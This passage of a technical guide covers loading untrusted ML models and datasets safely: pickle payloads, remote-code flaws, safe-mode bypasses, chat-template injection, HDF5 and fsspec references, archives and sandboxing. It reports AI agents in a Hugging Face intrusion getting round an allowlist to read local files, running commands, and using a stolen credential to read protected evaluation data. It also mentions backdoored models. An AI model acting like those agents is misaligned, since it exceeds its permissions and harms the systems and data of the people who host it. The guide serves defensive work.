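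A valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. Hugging Face notes that signed commits guarantee where a file came from but not that it is safe. An honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data, and an attacker can sign malware with a valid key. Provenance records, which describe how someone made a model and from what, have the same limit. Sharif adds that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification, so a reader has to trust whoever wrote the record.

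The team's own signature means only that this exact file passed these checks. The signer needs only the digests, so the team can keep its key away from every process that parses the artifact. The signer should also sign a record of the source repository, commit hash, input digests and conversion script version. If the source later turns out to be malicious, the team can use this record to find and withdraw every file made from it.

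### What survives conversion

Converting a checkpoint removes the pickle instructions but keeps the numbers, so any behaviour an attacker trained into them remains. A backdoored classifier might sort email accurately but file every message containing a certain phrase as routine. Such a model would pass all seven checks, and it would also pass the accuracy test unless the phrase appeared in the test emails. Qin and colleagues mention backdoors, poisoned training data and models that assemble malware from their outputs as separate risks, which DITTO is not designed to detect.

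Converting a dataset to a plain table leaves its contents unchanged. A schema can confirm that each label is one of the five categories, but not that it is the right one. Hostile text also survives conversion, such as an instruction aimed at a coding assistant or a dangerous command for a person to copy. Checks on tensor names and shapes would not have caught the two models that malspark found, which included such a command in every reply.

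The numbers can even hide stolen data if the open stage had access to any. Stricter format checks would do little about any of this, because the harmful content is valid data. The team can reduce the risk by limiting which actions the model's answers can trigger. A backdoor can do much less harm in an email classifier that only suggests a category for a person to confirm than in one that can delete or forward messages by itself.

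## Stopping model files from running code

The two main ways a model runs code on the machine that loads it are pickle payloads and remote code. Loader settings can block both, and the safe setting is now usually the default. But researchers found ways around the main settings in 2025 and 2026.

### How a pickle file runs code

The interpreter that runs a pickle file's instructions keeps its working values on a stack, where instructions add or remove items at the top. When the instructions end, the top item becomes the loaded object.

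Most pickle instructions only create plain values such as numbers, text and lists. The danger comes mainly from those that import a Python function by name and those that call it. Pickle has them because some objects can't be rebuilt from plain values alone. *PickleBall* explains that the author of a class can choose a function to rebuild its objects, and that Python then writes that function's name and arguments into the saved file.

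A complex number is a harmless example. Python saves 3 + 4i as a call to its built-in function `complex` with two arguments, and loading it takes these steps:

| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push text (twice) | Adds the names of a module and a function | "builtins", "complex" |
| Import by name | Replaces the two names with the function itself | `complex` |
| Push number (twice) | Adds the arguments | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
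| Make a pair | Groups the arguments | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| Call | Replaces the function and its arguments with the result | 3 + 4i |
| Stop | Returns the top item to the program | (empty) |

The import step accepts any function that Python can find, including functions that start other programs or delete files. The function runs before the program receives an object it could inspect. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

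PyTorch checkpoints contain a pickle of this kind. *Serialization semantics*, in PyTorch's current documentation, describes the usual checkpoint as an archive. Separate raw files hold the numbers, and a pickle holds the directions for assembling them into named arrays.

In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models, according to *PickleBall*. About 21% contained only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Qin and colleagues' lower figure of 9.3% covers only repositories created since July 2025, so pickle is probably more common among older models. A team that refuses all pickle files will therefore be unable to use some well-known models, but fewer each year.

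### Restricted pickle loaders

PyTorch has a restricted pickle interpreter, which users select with `weights_only=True`. It can't import anything while reading a file, and it can call only the functions on a short allowlist, which rebuild arrays and basic Python values. The restricted interpreter has been the default since version 2.6, unless the calling program supplies its own pickle module.

A script can turn off the default restriction. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` is worth setting in the sandbox because it applies the restriction to every call to PyTorch's loading function, including calls in such scripts and inside other libraries. A similarly named variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the restriction off wherever a script leaves the choice open, so it should not be set in the sandbox.

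If a file needs a function outside the allowlist, loading stops with an error. For trusted files only, the error message lists the options of turning the restriction off or adding the function to the allowlist. Adding a function lets the file call it with arguments its author chose. PyTorch also provides a tool that lists the functions a checkpoint needs without running the checkpoint, but the tool can miss types that the file builds during loading.

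The restricted loader has failed at least twice. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a checkpoint could run code despite `weights_only=True`. MSSP Alert, a security news site, advised users to upgrade to version 2.6.0. A second OSV entry, *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), covers a flaw in how the loader checked instructions and array sizes, which let a crafted file corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it, so that is the oldest version a team should use. PyTorch warns that further memory corruption is possible and that `weights_only=True` doesn't prevent denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the machine's memory.

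Compatibility is a more common problem. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a function outside PyTorch's allowlist. One such model, a language model for the flair library, had over a million downloads. Flair's loading function turns the restriction off, so people who use it never see the setting. If the environment variable is set, the load should fail instead.

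*PickleBall* also presents a loader of the same name that tailors the allowlist to each library. Before loading, it analyses the library's source code to work out which classes and functions the library's genuine models need, then permits only those. In tests, it loaded 201 of 252 harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 malicious ones, some of which were real and some constructed. The best existing restricted loader, PyTorch's, loaded 22% fewer harmless models. PickleBall added about 2.6% to the loading time.

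The result is strong evidence that a tailored allowlist stops ordinary pickle attacks, but weaker evidence about payloads built from functions the library needs, which the researchers accept are still possible. When PickleBall rejects a harmless model, the team can open it with the ordinary loader inside the sandbox, then convert it to safetensors.

### How a loader runs a repository's Python files

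Remote code runs even if the weights are in a safe format. In transformers, loading works roughly like this:

1. The loader reads the repository's configuration file.
2. It looks for an entry that names a Python file and a class inside it. The entry can also point to a file in another repository.
3. It checks the setting `trust_remote_code`. If this is off, the loader uses its own code for the design, or stops with an error if it has none.
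4. If the setting is on, the loader downloads the named file, along with other files from the repository that it needs, and imports it. Importing a Python file runs every statement at its top level, so the publisher's code runs before the model exists.
5. The loader creates the model from the publisher's class.

The setting is off by default. Turning it off explicitly is safer than leaving it out, because transformers has sometimes responded to a missing value by asking the user whether to run the code. Many people don't understand the question. Siddiq and colleagues found developers who thought the setting only allowed the library to read metadata, and others who confused it with choosing a model version.

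Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five hubs and ran several code-checking tools on the files that could be reached during loading. The last three columns give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found at least one weakness.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
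| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | No findings |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | No findings |

That makes about 46,000 repositories, nearly 80% of them on Hugging Face. The weakness rates mostly reflect careless programming rather than malice. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which are debugging checks and rarely dangerous. Over 98% of CodeQL's alerts there came from one rule about how code compares secrets. The researchers also searched for malware signatures, but 83% of the matches on Hugging Face were for a marker of a 3D drawing format.

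Two less common findings matter more here. Unsafe deserialization was the leading weakness in Semgrep's results on every hub, so some custom code opens pickle files itself. Enabling remote code for those repositories can undo the protection of a restricted loader. Bandit also found 3,803 places on Hugging Face where custom code downloads something else from the hub unsafely, typically without fixing the version, so pinning such a repository to a commit doesn't control everything it will run.

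Users can't rely on the hubs to contain this code. None of the five comprehensively sandboxed it, and only OpenMMLab, with its 16 repositories, had maintainers review every contribution.

### Formats and their settings

| Format | What it can hold | Safe setting and current default | What has broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Any Python object, and calls to any function | None | Nothing needs to break, because running code is a normal feature |
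| PyTorch weights-only | Arrays and basic values, in a pickle | `weights_only=True`, the default since 2.6 | Code execution, fixed in 2.6.0; memory corruption, fixed in 2.10.0 |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers and a table of contents | None needed | No known code execution through the format; a conversion tool could run code |
| Keras | Architecture, weights and training state; some layers can hold Python code | `safe_mode=True`, the default | Several bypasses in 2025 and 2026, the latest fixed in 3.15.0 |
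| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations, some of which use files or the network | None | Unsafe by design for untrusted files |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations; weights can be in separate files | None; avoid add-on operation libraries | File paths that led outside the model's folder, in versions up to 1.15.0 |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template | Depends on the program that reads it | Memory errors in llama.cpp's reader; unsafe templates in llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72 |

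Safetensors is the best choice for weights because a file contains only a header in JSON, a common text format for structured data, followed by raw numbers. Hugging Face created the format because pickle files could run malicious code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A 100 MB limit on the header also prevents a malformed file from exhausting memory, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

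Trail of Bits (2023) audited the software and found that several checks on array sizes and positions were missing. It also found that the format's JSON rules were loose enough for two programs to read the same header differently. A team can avoid that problem by using the same library for the release checks and the final load.

The audit also found a code execution flaw in a utility that converts PyTorch files. However, EleutherAI, which jointly commissioned the audit, reports in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that there was no critical flaw leading to code execution. The likely explanation is that EleutherAI meant the format and its library, while the utility was at risk because it has to open a pickle file before converting it.

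A safetensors file also gives no protection if the loader opens a pickle copy stored beside it. Repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, according to *PickleBall*, so the fetch stage should exclude the pickle copies.

When *PickleBall* came out in 2025, no known real-world attack had used SavedModel or ONNX files, but the two formats differ in risk. SavedModel has no safe mode, so a team should open it only in the sandbox. ONNX limits a model to a fixed set of operations, and Digregorio and colleagues note that scikit-learn's documentation calls it the "most secure solution" for saving models. But ONNX files can also use extra operations from outside libraries, and those libraries are ordinary programs that need the same caution as remote code.

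### Why safe modes keep failing

Keras and Skops have a harder task than safetensors because they save a complete model, including its structure, and are meant to load it safely. Both describe the structure in JSON, which can't run code. But the loader turns names in the JSON into Python classes and functions, so a wrong name can have the same effect as a malicious pickle.

Of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in these loaders, three were in Keras:

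- The configuration could name almost any Python function as a layer of the model. Version 3.9 restricted the names to a list of trusted modules.
- A file could still misuse functions from Keras itself, including one that turned safe mode off. A later fix added further restrictions and blocked several internal functions.
- Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format until version 3.11.3.

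Two of the flaws in Skops arose because the names the library showed users for approval could differ from the functions it then used. A user could approve something as harmless as a whole number, and the library would use a different function. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws. The third flaw was in a tool for writing model descriptions, which used an unrestricted pickle loader to open any file that was not a valid Skops archive. Since version 0.13.0, users have to allow this explicitly.

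More Keras flaws followed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* (2026) describes a type of layer that loaded an attacker's SavedModel from outside the file, even in safe mode. The attacker's operations then ran when someone used the model. The security company Aikido (2026) lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 as affected and 3.13.2 as fixed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), named after the flaw's number in a public catalogue, describes a fault in the next series. Keras treated an unset safe mode as off when a program rebuilt a layer in a particular way. Corgea's *CVE-2026-12481 Keras Lambda Safe Mode Deserialization RCE* puts the fix in version 3.15.0.

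Most of these fixes block a particular route but leave the underlying flexibility in place, so further bypasses are likely. This is the best argument for formats that can't describe code at all. Keras's documentation is also out of date. *Whole model saving & loading* lists safe mode as the default but still describes it as covering only the newer file format.

Old library versions stay in use for a long time. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9.0 came out, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. Building the sandbox from a fixed list of recent packages keeps old versions out of it.

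The names of the settings can also mislead people. Digregorio and colleagues showed the 53 practitioners in their survey short loading scripts, without telling them the survey was about security. When a script had Keras's safe mode on instead of off, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting had a smaller effect, raising comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and reducing the number worried from 28 to 13.

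The survey was small and recruited people through social media and direct contact, so its numbers may not apply to the whole field. But the difference between the two settings is striking, because PyTorch's setting permits much less than Keras's. The word "safe" may have reassured people more than a description of what the setting does. The researchers also point out that `weights_only` requires users to get the model's code from somewhere, which some may have seen as a risk.

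### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers to show who wrote each part. This text is assembled by a chat template, a small program in Jinja, which is a language with conditions, loops and function calls. Publishers usually ship the template with the tokenizer's configuration, and GGUF stores it in the same file as the weights. A repository with no Python files and no pickle can therefore still contain a program. The template runs each time someone sends a message, so a test that only loads the model won't run it.

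How much a template can do depends on the software that runs it. Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to Python's internals, and transformers uses it. Llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, used Jinja's ordinary mode until version 0.2.72, so a crafted template could run any code on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359). The sandboxed mode has had vulnerabilities too, including one that Jinja 3.1.6 fixed in March 2025. Hugging Face's dataset workers had a similar weakness in July 2026 because they evaluated template expressions in untrusted files.

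A template that can't escape its sandbox still controls what the model reads. It can add an instruction that the user never sees, such as one to recommend a certain website whenever someone asks about software. File scanners that look for dangerous functions are unlikely to flag the instruction, because it is ordinary English.

The simplest protection is to discard the publisher's template and use one from a trusted source. Most fine-tuned models keep the template of the model they came from, so the team can use the original developer's version. If the two differ, someone should read the changes before using the publisher's version. Templates are usually short enough to read in full.

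### Flaws that bypassed the remote-code setting

In some versions of Hugging Face's libraries, a repository's Python code could run even when remote code was disabled. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how one extra field in a configuration file could cause this in the transformers library (CVE-2026-4372).

The flaw came from a combination of features. When transformers read a configuration, it copied every field into its settings, including fields that only the library should set. One of those fields selected the code for attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to each other. Transformers could download such code, called a kernel, from any repository on the hub and import it without checking `trust_remote_code`, so a publisher could point the field to their own Python package.

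According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed it. The CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution* record (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, which is a simpler rule to follow. Transformers now ignores the field in downloaded configurations and requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside an official collection. Pluto Security notes that the first fix blocks particular fields rather than allowing only known ones, so a future internal field could cause the same problem.

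People downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times before the flaw was fixed, but downloaded the `kernels` package only about 1.7 million times. Download counts include many repeat installations, but the gap suggests that only a small share of users were exposed. Pluto Security argues that these users were the more valuable targets, because the package is common on GPU machines in production.

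The late disclosure affected more people. The release notes for 5.3.0 mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine fixes, and the CVE record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. A team that waits for security notices before upgrading would have used a vulnerable version for most of that time, so rebuilding the sandbox regularly with current libraries is better.

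*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. All three arose because the function that downloads a repository checked for custom code, but a later step decided which code to import. Anything that made the two steps read different files bypassed the check.

- CVE-2026-44827: If the user didn't name any custom code, the import step turned the missing name into an actual file name. It then ran that file if the repository had one, and the check didn't look for it.
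- CVE-2026-45804: Diffusers fetched the configuration first and the other files in a second request. A publisher could add custom code in the gap of about 0.3 seconds. Few downloads would fall in the gap, but a popular repository could catch some victims by changing back and forth repeatedly.
- CVE-2026-44513: The check missed code from a second repository that the user had named. It didn't run at all when the model was in a local folder.

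Debian's *CVE-2026-44827*, GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* all list versions before 0.38.0 as affected. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to where the library imports code. Hugging Face released it at the end of April, three months before Zaban and Shani published the details.

The local-folder flaw is especially relevant to a pipeline that separates fetching from opening, because the open stage always loads from a local folder. With an older version of Diffusers, the remote-code setting would not have protected that pipeline. A fetch stage that refuses Python files would have prevented the attack, since the loader would have had nothing to import. It would also have blocked attacks that used the file-name flaw, and pinning a commit would have ensured that both requests read the same version of the repository. In the transformers case, the harmful code was in a different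 repository from the model, so a sandbox without network access could not have downloaded it.

### When a model needs its own code

The transformers library may have added support for a model's design since the publisher released the model. DeepSeek-R1's repository contains custom code, for example, but transformers has included its own code for that design since version 4.51. Upgrading the library is the easiest solution if the new version works with the rest of the team's software. Otherwise the team can review the publisher's code, write its own version or keep the model in the sandbox permanently.

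A reviewer starts with the Python files named in the configuration and follows their imports. Siddiq and colleagues found that loading could reach 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in their collection, so a reviewer can often skip nearly half. The reviewer looks for code that Python assembles as it runs, since their method can miss it, and for network connections, operating system commands, pickle files and further downloads. The team then saves the approved files with the model at a full commit hash.

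Pinning a model's version may not stop new code from running. Zaban and Shani found that some loading functions in transformers fix the version of the configuration but still fetch the newest code. The library prints a warning and runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for the code version, but loading the approved files from a local folder with no network is more dependable.

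Reviewing model code takes a skilled person's time, and the team has to repeat the review for every update. The code is often more than a thousand lines long, and a patient attacker can make a harmful line look like a mistake. Even approved code should therefore run without credentials or network access.

Porting means writing a new implementation of the architecture, or adapting one from a trusted library, and loading the publisher's weights into it with remote code off. To check the port, the team runs both versions on the same inputs in the sandbox and compares the outputs, which should match apart from rounding. Porting can take days, and the team then has to maintain the new code. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers who edited model files or patched the library to avoid remote code often had maintenance problems afterwards. But the team can run the ported model outside the sandbox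 without any of the publisher's code. Porting is worth the effort for a model that the team expects to use for years.

Keeping the model in the sandbox takes the least work at first, so it suits a short trial. The work grows if the trial succeeds, because every training run and prediction then has to happen in the sandbox, and any data the model processes has to be moved there too. Deployment can also be difficult, since developers in Siddiq and colleagues' study reported that managed hosting services restricted remote code. The team with the customer emails can avoid these problems by choosing a standard design such as BERT, which will probably sort messages into five categories just as well.

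## Stopping dataset files from running code or reading local files

Safe settings for loading models don't block every way a dataset can run code or read local files. Besides examples, many dataset formats contain instructions for the loader, such as where to find the rest of the data, which decoder to use or how much memory to reserve. The publisher writes these instructions, and the loader follows them with the permissions of whoever started it.

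Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without access to a resource gets a trusted program to use its own access for them. Heber and Pourmal's *HDF5 Audit Report* (2026) found this problem in several programs that open HDF5, the array format used in the Hugging Face intrusion. Malicious HDF5 files could make these programs return local files, run code embedded in a saved model or use up the machine's memory. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, concludes in its summary *HDF5 beyond the file* that "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data".

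### Loading scripts

Some datasets are split across many files, or come in a format that no standard library reads. Publishers used to handle this with a loading script, a Python file that downloaded the files, parsed them and returned the examples. Hugging Face's `datasets` library imported and ran the script, as `transformers` does with a model's remote code.

Hugging Face removed support for dataset scripts in version 4.0.0 of its `datasets` library, in July 2025. The `trust_remote_code` setting no longer works for datasets, and loading a repository that depends on a script now produces an error. Hugging Face had earlier turned off the hub's preview of such datasets because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

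Publishers now upload ordinary data files instead of scripts, such as CSV or Parquet (a compressed table format that groups values by column), and the library reads them with its own code. For older datasets, a reply in another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, suggests either using a converted copy or downgrading the library to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Downgrading restores scripts for every dataset the sandbox opens, so the converted copy is much safer. But the copy may come from a different account, so the team should treat it as a new artifact.

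If nobody has published a copy, the team can run the script once in the sandbox and keep only the resulting table. Many scripts download their own data, which fails without a network, so someone first has to read the script, fetch the data separately and change the script to read it from disk.

### HDF5 files that refer to other files

External storage, the HDF5 feature used in the first theft at Hugging Face, lets an HDF5 file refer to data stored in another file. A laboratory might use it to describe an instrument's output in a small HDF5 file without copying the data. But the HDF5 library doesn't check what the other file contains, so a malicious HDF5 file can name any file that the program has permission to read, including one that holds passwords.

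The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* points out that the feature dates from 1998 and worked as intended in July 2026. The organisation has an interest in defending its format, but it is right that updating the HDF5 library would not have stopped the theft. The program that opens the file therefore has to refuse the reference.

HDF5 has other features that need the same caution. The table includes checks for h5py, the usual Python library for the format.

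| Feature | Legitimate use | What an attacker can gain | Check or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| External storage | Keeping raw values in a separate file | The contents of any readable file | Reject datasets whose `external` property lists a file |
| External link | Using an object from another HDF5 file | Data from other HDF5 files | Inspect the link itself, and reject it without opening its target |
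| Virtual dataset | Presenting several HDF5 files as one array | Data from other HDF5 files | Reject datasets whose `is_virtual` property is true |
| Filter plugin | Adding compression methods | Code execution, if the attacker can also put a plugin where the library looks | Set `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD=::` to disable dynamic plugins |

Keras made the mistake of checking for only one of these features. Its developers blocked external storage after a file-reading flaw, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12480* describes how virtual datasets still let a malicious model read other HDF5 files. Keras 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 fixed the remaining flaw.

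No single h5py setting turns off all these references. According to Heber and Pourmal, h5py's maintainers said that checking each dataset was possible but laborious, and recommended sandboxing for files that users really don't trust. The maintainers also asked the HDF5 project for a common control, but Heber and Pourmal found only proposals and a prototype, so for now a team has to write its own check.

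The check and the load must also use the same file, which the read-only intake store and recorded digests already ensure.

### fsspec references and template evaluation

The Python library fsspec lets programs read files from local disks, websites and cloud storage through a single interface. It supports reference files, which map names to ranges of bytes in other files. Climate scientists, for example, use them to read part of a large archive without downloading or converting all of it. A reference file may contain many thousands of nearly identical addresses, so the format allows templates for the repeated parts.

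A malicious reference can point to a local file. The templates are also dangerous because fsspec can evaluate them with Jinja, the language that chat templates use. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's workers evaluated the templates without Jinja's sandbox, which let the agents run commands on those workers.

Turning on the sandbox would have made the attack harder, but the sandbox has had flaws too. Jinja 3.1.6 fixed one, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes an attack that works with or without the sandbox if the attacker controls both the template's text and its file name. Turning off evaluation is better, since a dataset's configuration rarely needs a programming language to specify where the data is. Hatagale's *What is ML data-loader injection?* also recommends checking the configuration against a strict schema.

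The simplest policy is to refuse reference files. If a team needs one, a script in the sandbox can read it as plain JSON, reject any template expressions and write out the addresses. The team then checks them against its allowlist and sends the approved ones to the fetch stage.

### The allowlist that ignored local paths

In July 2026, the agents got around Hugging Face's allowlist of web addresses by reading local files. The allowlist restricted where a dataset could download from, and reading a local file involves no download. The path was also inside the HDF5 file, so the HDF5 library probably followed it after the loader had checked the addresses.

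A safer loader resolves every reference to its final location and checks that location, whatever type of address the publisher used. It rejects address types it doesn't recognise. It also has to check references that appear only after it opens a file, including those that another library would normally follow automatically.

For a local path, the loader should follow any links, work out the real location and confirm that it is inside the dataset's folder. Checking the path for suspicious characters is not enough, because an ordinary-looking name can be a link to a file outside the folder. ONNX's test suite covers absolute paths, symbolic links (files that redirect to another path), links in a parent folder and hard links. A hard link is a second name for an existing file, so it has no redirection to follow and needs a separate check. Heber and Pourmal also recommend refusing paths that depend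 on the program's current folder and logging every reference the loader resolves.

The `datasets` library had a similar flaw. In a folder of images or audio, a metadata table names the file for each example. MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes how a name in that table could lead outside the folder and make the library read a local file. When the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to the hub, the new copy included that file's contents, and the attacker could read them if the copy was public.

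OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) lists versions of the datasets library up to 5.0.0 as affected. Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), released on 9 November, probably includes the fix, since the OSV record mentioned it in July. The record identifies the fix by commit rather than version number, so the team should confirm that the version it uses contains that commit.

### When reading a file is enough

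An attacker who can read files but not run code may still get into other systems. OpenAI reports that one agent used a dataset-server credential from the agents' shared message board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. The credential, which probably came from the HDF5 file read, worked from outside, so the agent didn't need to run anything on a Hugging Face worker.

The attacker still needs a way to see the file's contents. Hugging Face's service returned them in its normal reply. SecureLayer7, a security company, notes that an error message or a model's weights can also expose them. For instance, a model may memorise a secret in its training examples and repeat it to users.

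Environment variables are the most convenient place for an attacker to look for secrets, so the program that starts the loader should pass it only the variables it needs. Deleting a secret later from within Python is unreliable because Linux can still show the environment the process started with.

A minimal filesystem limits what else the attacker can read. Heber (2026) advises giving programs that read untrusted HDF5 files as little filesystem access as possible. The sandbox should contain the required software, one read-only artifact and an empty output folder, but no home directory, other projects or source code from the surrounding service. An attacker who managed to read files would then find little beyond public software, system details and their own dataset.

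The team that sorts emails should also convert the public dataset in one job, then start a separate job that has access to its customers' messages, so that the original file never shares a filesystem with the private data.

### Pickled objects in arrays and tables

NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, saves one array in an `.npy` file or several in an `.npz` archive. It stores an ordinary array as a short description followed by raw numbers. But NumPy can also save an array of Python objects, such as lists of different lengths, and it stores those objects as a pickle. Loading them can run code, just as loading a pickled model can.

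NumPy refuses to load object arrays when `allow_pickle=False`, which has been the default since version 1.16.3, released in 2019. Many older scripts turn pickle back on to avoid the error. NumPy will then also load a file that contains only a pickle, even if its name ends in `.npy`. A team that needs an object array should load it once in the sandbox and convert it to plain columns.

Other data formats can contain pickles too. The table library pandas can store Python objects as pickles in an HDF5 file, so a file with no external references can still run code when pandas opens it. H5py returns the same pickles as plain bytes. WebDataset, a library for training from tar archives, chooses a decoder for each file by its extension, and its standard decoders have included one for pickle.

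Even Parquet files could run code when read with versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 of PyArrow, the main Python library for the format (CVE-2023-47248). The code came from a malicious file's metadata, and version 14.0.1 stopped loading the type of metadata responsible. Parquet is still a good format for clean output, but untrusted Parquet files need to be read in a sandbox with a current version of the library.

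### Archives that write outside their folder

Large datasets often arrive as tar or zip archives. File names in an archive can include folders, and the extraction tool adds each name to the destination path. A malicious name can make the tool write a file outside the destination folder. A tar archive can also contain a link to an outside folder, followed by a file that the tool writes through that link.

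This lets the attacker create or replace files. The attacker could then run code by replacing a Python file that a later job imports, or by adding an HDF5 plugin to a folder that the library searches. OpenAI says its agents tested writing files through archives during the intrusion, but doesn't report any damage from it.

Python's tar module has a `data` filter that blocks special files, such as devices, and any links or paths that lead outside the destination folder. The filter is the default from Python 3.14, but scripts on earlier versions have to select it. In June 2025, Python's developers fixed several ways to bypass it (including CVE-2025-4517), so the team also needs a current release of its Python version.

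According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), the `datasets` library, up to version 5.0.0, also followed links that an attacker had already placed where it was about to extract an archive. The attacker needs access to the same machine, so the flaw matters mainly on shared servers. Extracting into a new, empty folder in a sandbox that no other job uses avoids the problem.

During extraction, only the destination directory should be writable. The sandbox should also limit the total size and number of extracted files, because a small archive can expand until it fills the disk. Where possible, the loader can read files directly from the archive, so their names are never used as paths on disk.

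### Flaws in decoders

A decoder turns compressed bytes into pixels, sound or columns of values. Most decoders are written in C or C++ for speed. If a decoder uses an incorrect size from a file without checking it, it may read or write beyond the memory it reserved. Reading too far can reveal secrets, and writing too far can crash the program or let an attacker run code. These flaws are programming errors in code that must run to read the data, so no setting can turn them off.

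HDF5 has had both out-of-bounds writes and out-of-bounds reads. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-352* describes a crafted file that could make versions before 1.14.4-2 write beyond the reserved memory, although nobody has established whether an attacker could use this to run code. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1162* describes a file whose inconsistent array sizes could make the library read too far. OpenAI reports that an agent used a separate HDF5 technique to make a Hugging Face worker return a piece of neighbouring memory. OpenAI doesn't identify the faulty software, but an update can fix the kind of bug this attack used, which isn't true of the external storage attack.

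More such flaws are likely. Heber and Pourmal found that HDF5's past vulnerabilities often came from using sizes and positions in a file before checking them. Some of the remaining checks are assertions, which release versions of a program may leave out. A rough estimate is that there are 50 to 100 of these assertions, but nobody has confirmed how many are dangerous. In one case, a development version crashed when a file gave a record size of zero.

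Image decoders have similar problems. In 2023, attackers exploited a memory flaw (CVE-2023-4863) in the WebP image library, which Python's Pillow library also included. For audio and video, the `datasets` library has used FFmpeg since version 4.0.0. FFmpeg supports many formats, including playlists that refer to other files, so the team should accept only the few formats it expects.

The `datasets` library usually decodes an image or recording when a program reads that example, not when it first loads the dataset. A malicious file can therefore load harmlessly in the sandbox and exploit the decoder later, during training. To prevent this, the team can decode every example in the sandbox and save the results in a simpler form. The email team doesn't need images or sound, so it can drop those columns without decoding them.

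Valid files can also exhaust the machine's memory. Heber and Pourmal cite a flaw in Keras, which reserved memory for whatever array size a file declared. An HDF5 file can declare an array far larger than the file itself, so the loader has to check the declared size before reading the values.

### Opening a dataset in an unfamiliar format

Suppose the email team finds 50,000 labelled messages in a file ending in `.h5`, the usual extension for HDF5. The file is already in the read-only intake store, and all of these steps take place in the sandbox:

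1. **Identify the true format.** A script checks the file's opening bytes instead of trusting its name. Parquet files begin and end with `PAR1`, for example, while HDF5 files have an eight-byte signature. That signature can also appear further into an HDF5 file, so the start of the file may look like another format. The team expects it at the beginning and rejects the file if it isn't there.
2. **Turn off references and evaluation.** The team disables HDF5 plugins, then uses h5py to list the file's contents. It rejects external storage, external links and virtual datasets. It doesn't open the file with pandas, which might load a pickle. For other formats, this step also means turning off pickle and templates.
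3. **Set limits on size and time.** If the longest plausible message is 10,000 bytes, 50,000 messages need at most 500 MB. The script multiplies the declared number of items by their declared size and stops if the result is larger. It can't do this for text of varying length, so it reads those messages in small batches and keeps a running total. The process also has limits of 2 GB of memory and ten minutes, in case the declared sizes are wrong or the decoder gets stuck.
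4. **Write out plain data.** The script copies only the message text and label into a new Parquet file, or a text file with one example per line. It leaves behind the original metadata, attachments and any columns it doesn't recognise. The new file then goes to the release stage, which checks it in a separate process.

If any step fails, the team should find out why before relaxing a setting. An honest publisher may have used external storage for convenience. In that case, the team can fetch the missing file separately and add its contents to the plain table.

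## Choosing a container or a virtual machine

Safe loader settings make untrusted code less likely to run. If it runs anyway, the barrier around the sandbox determines whether it can reach the rest of the machine. A container shares the host's kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker usually has to break through more to reach the host, but a virtual machine can be slower and makes GPUs harder to use.

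### How a container isolates a process

Linux has no single container feature. Programs such as Docker build a container from several features of the kernel:

- Namespaces give a group of processes its own set of folders, processes and network connections. Code in the container can't open a host folder that isn't in its set.
- Control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the group can use.
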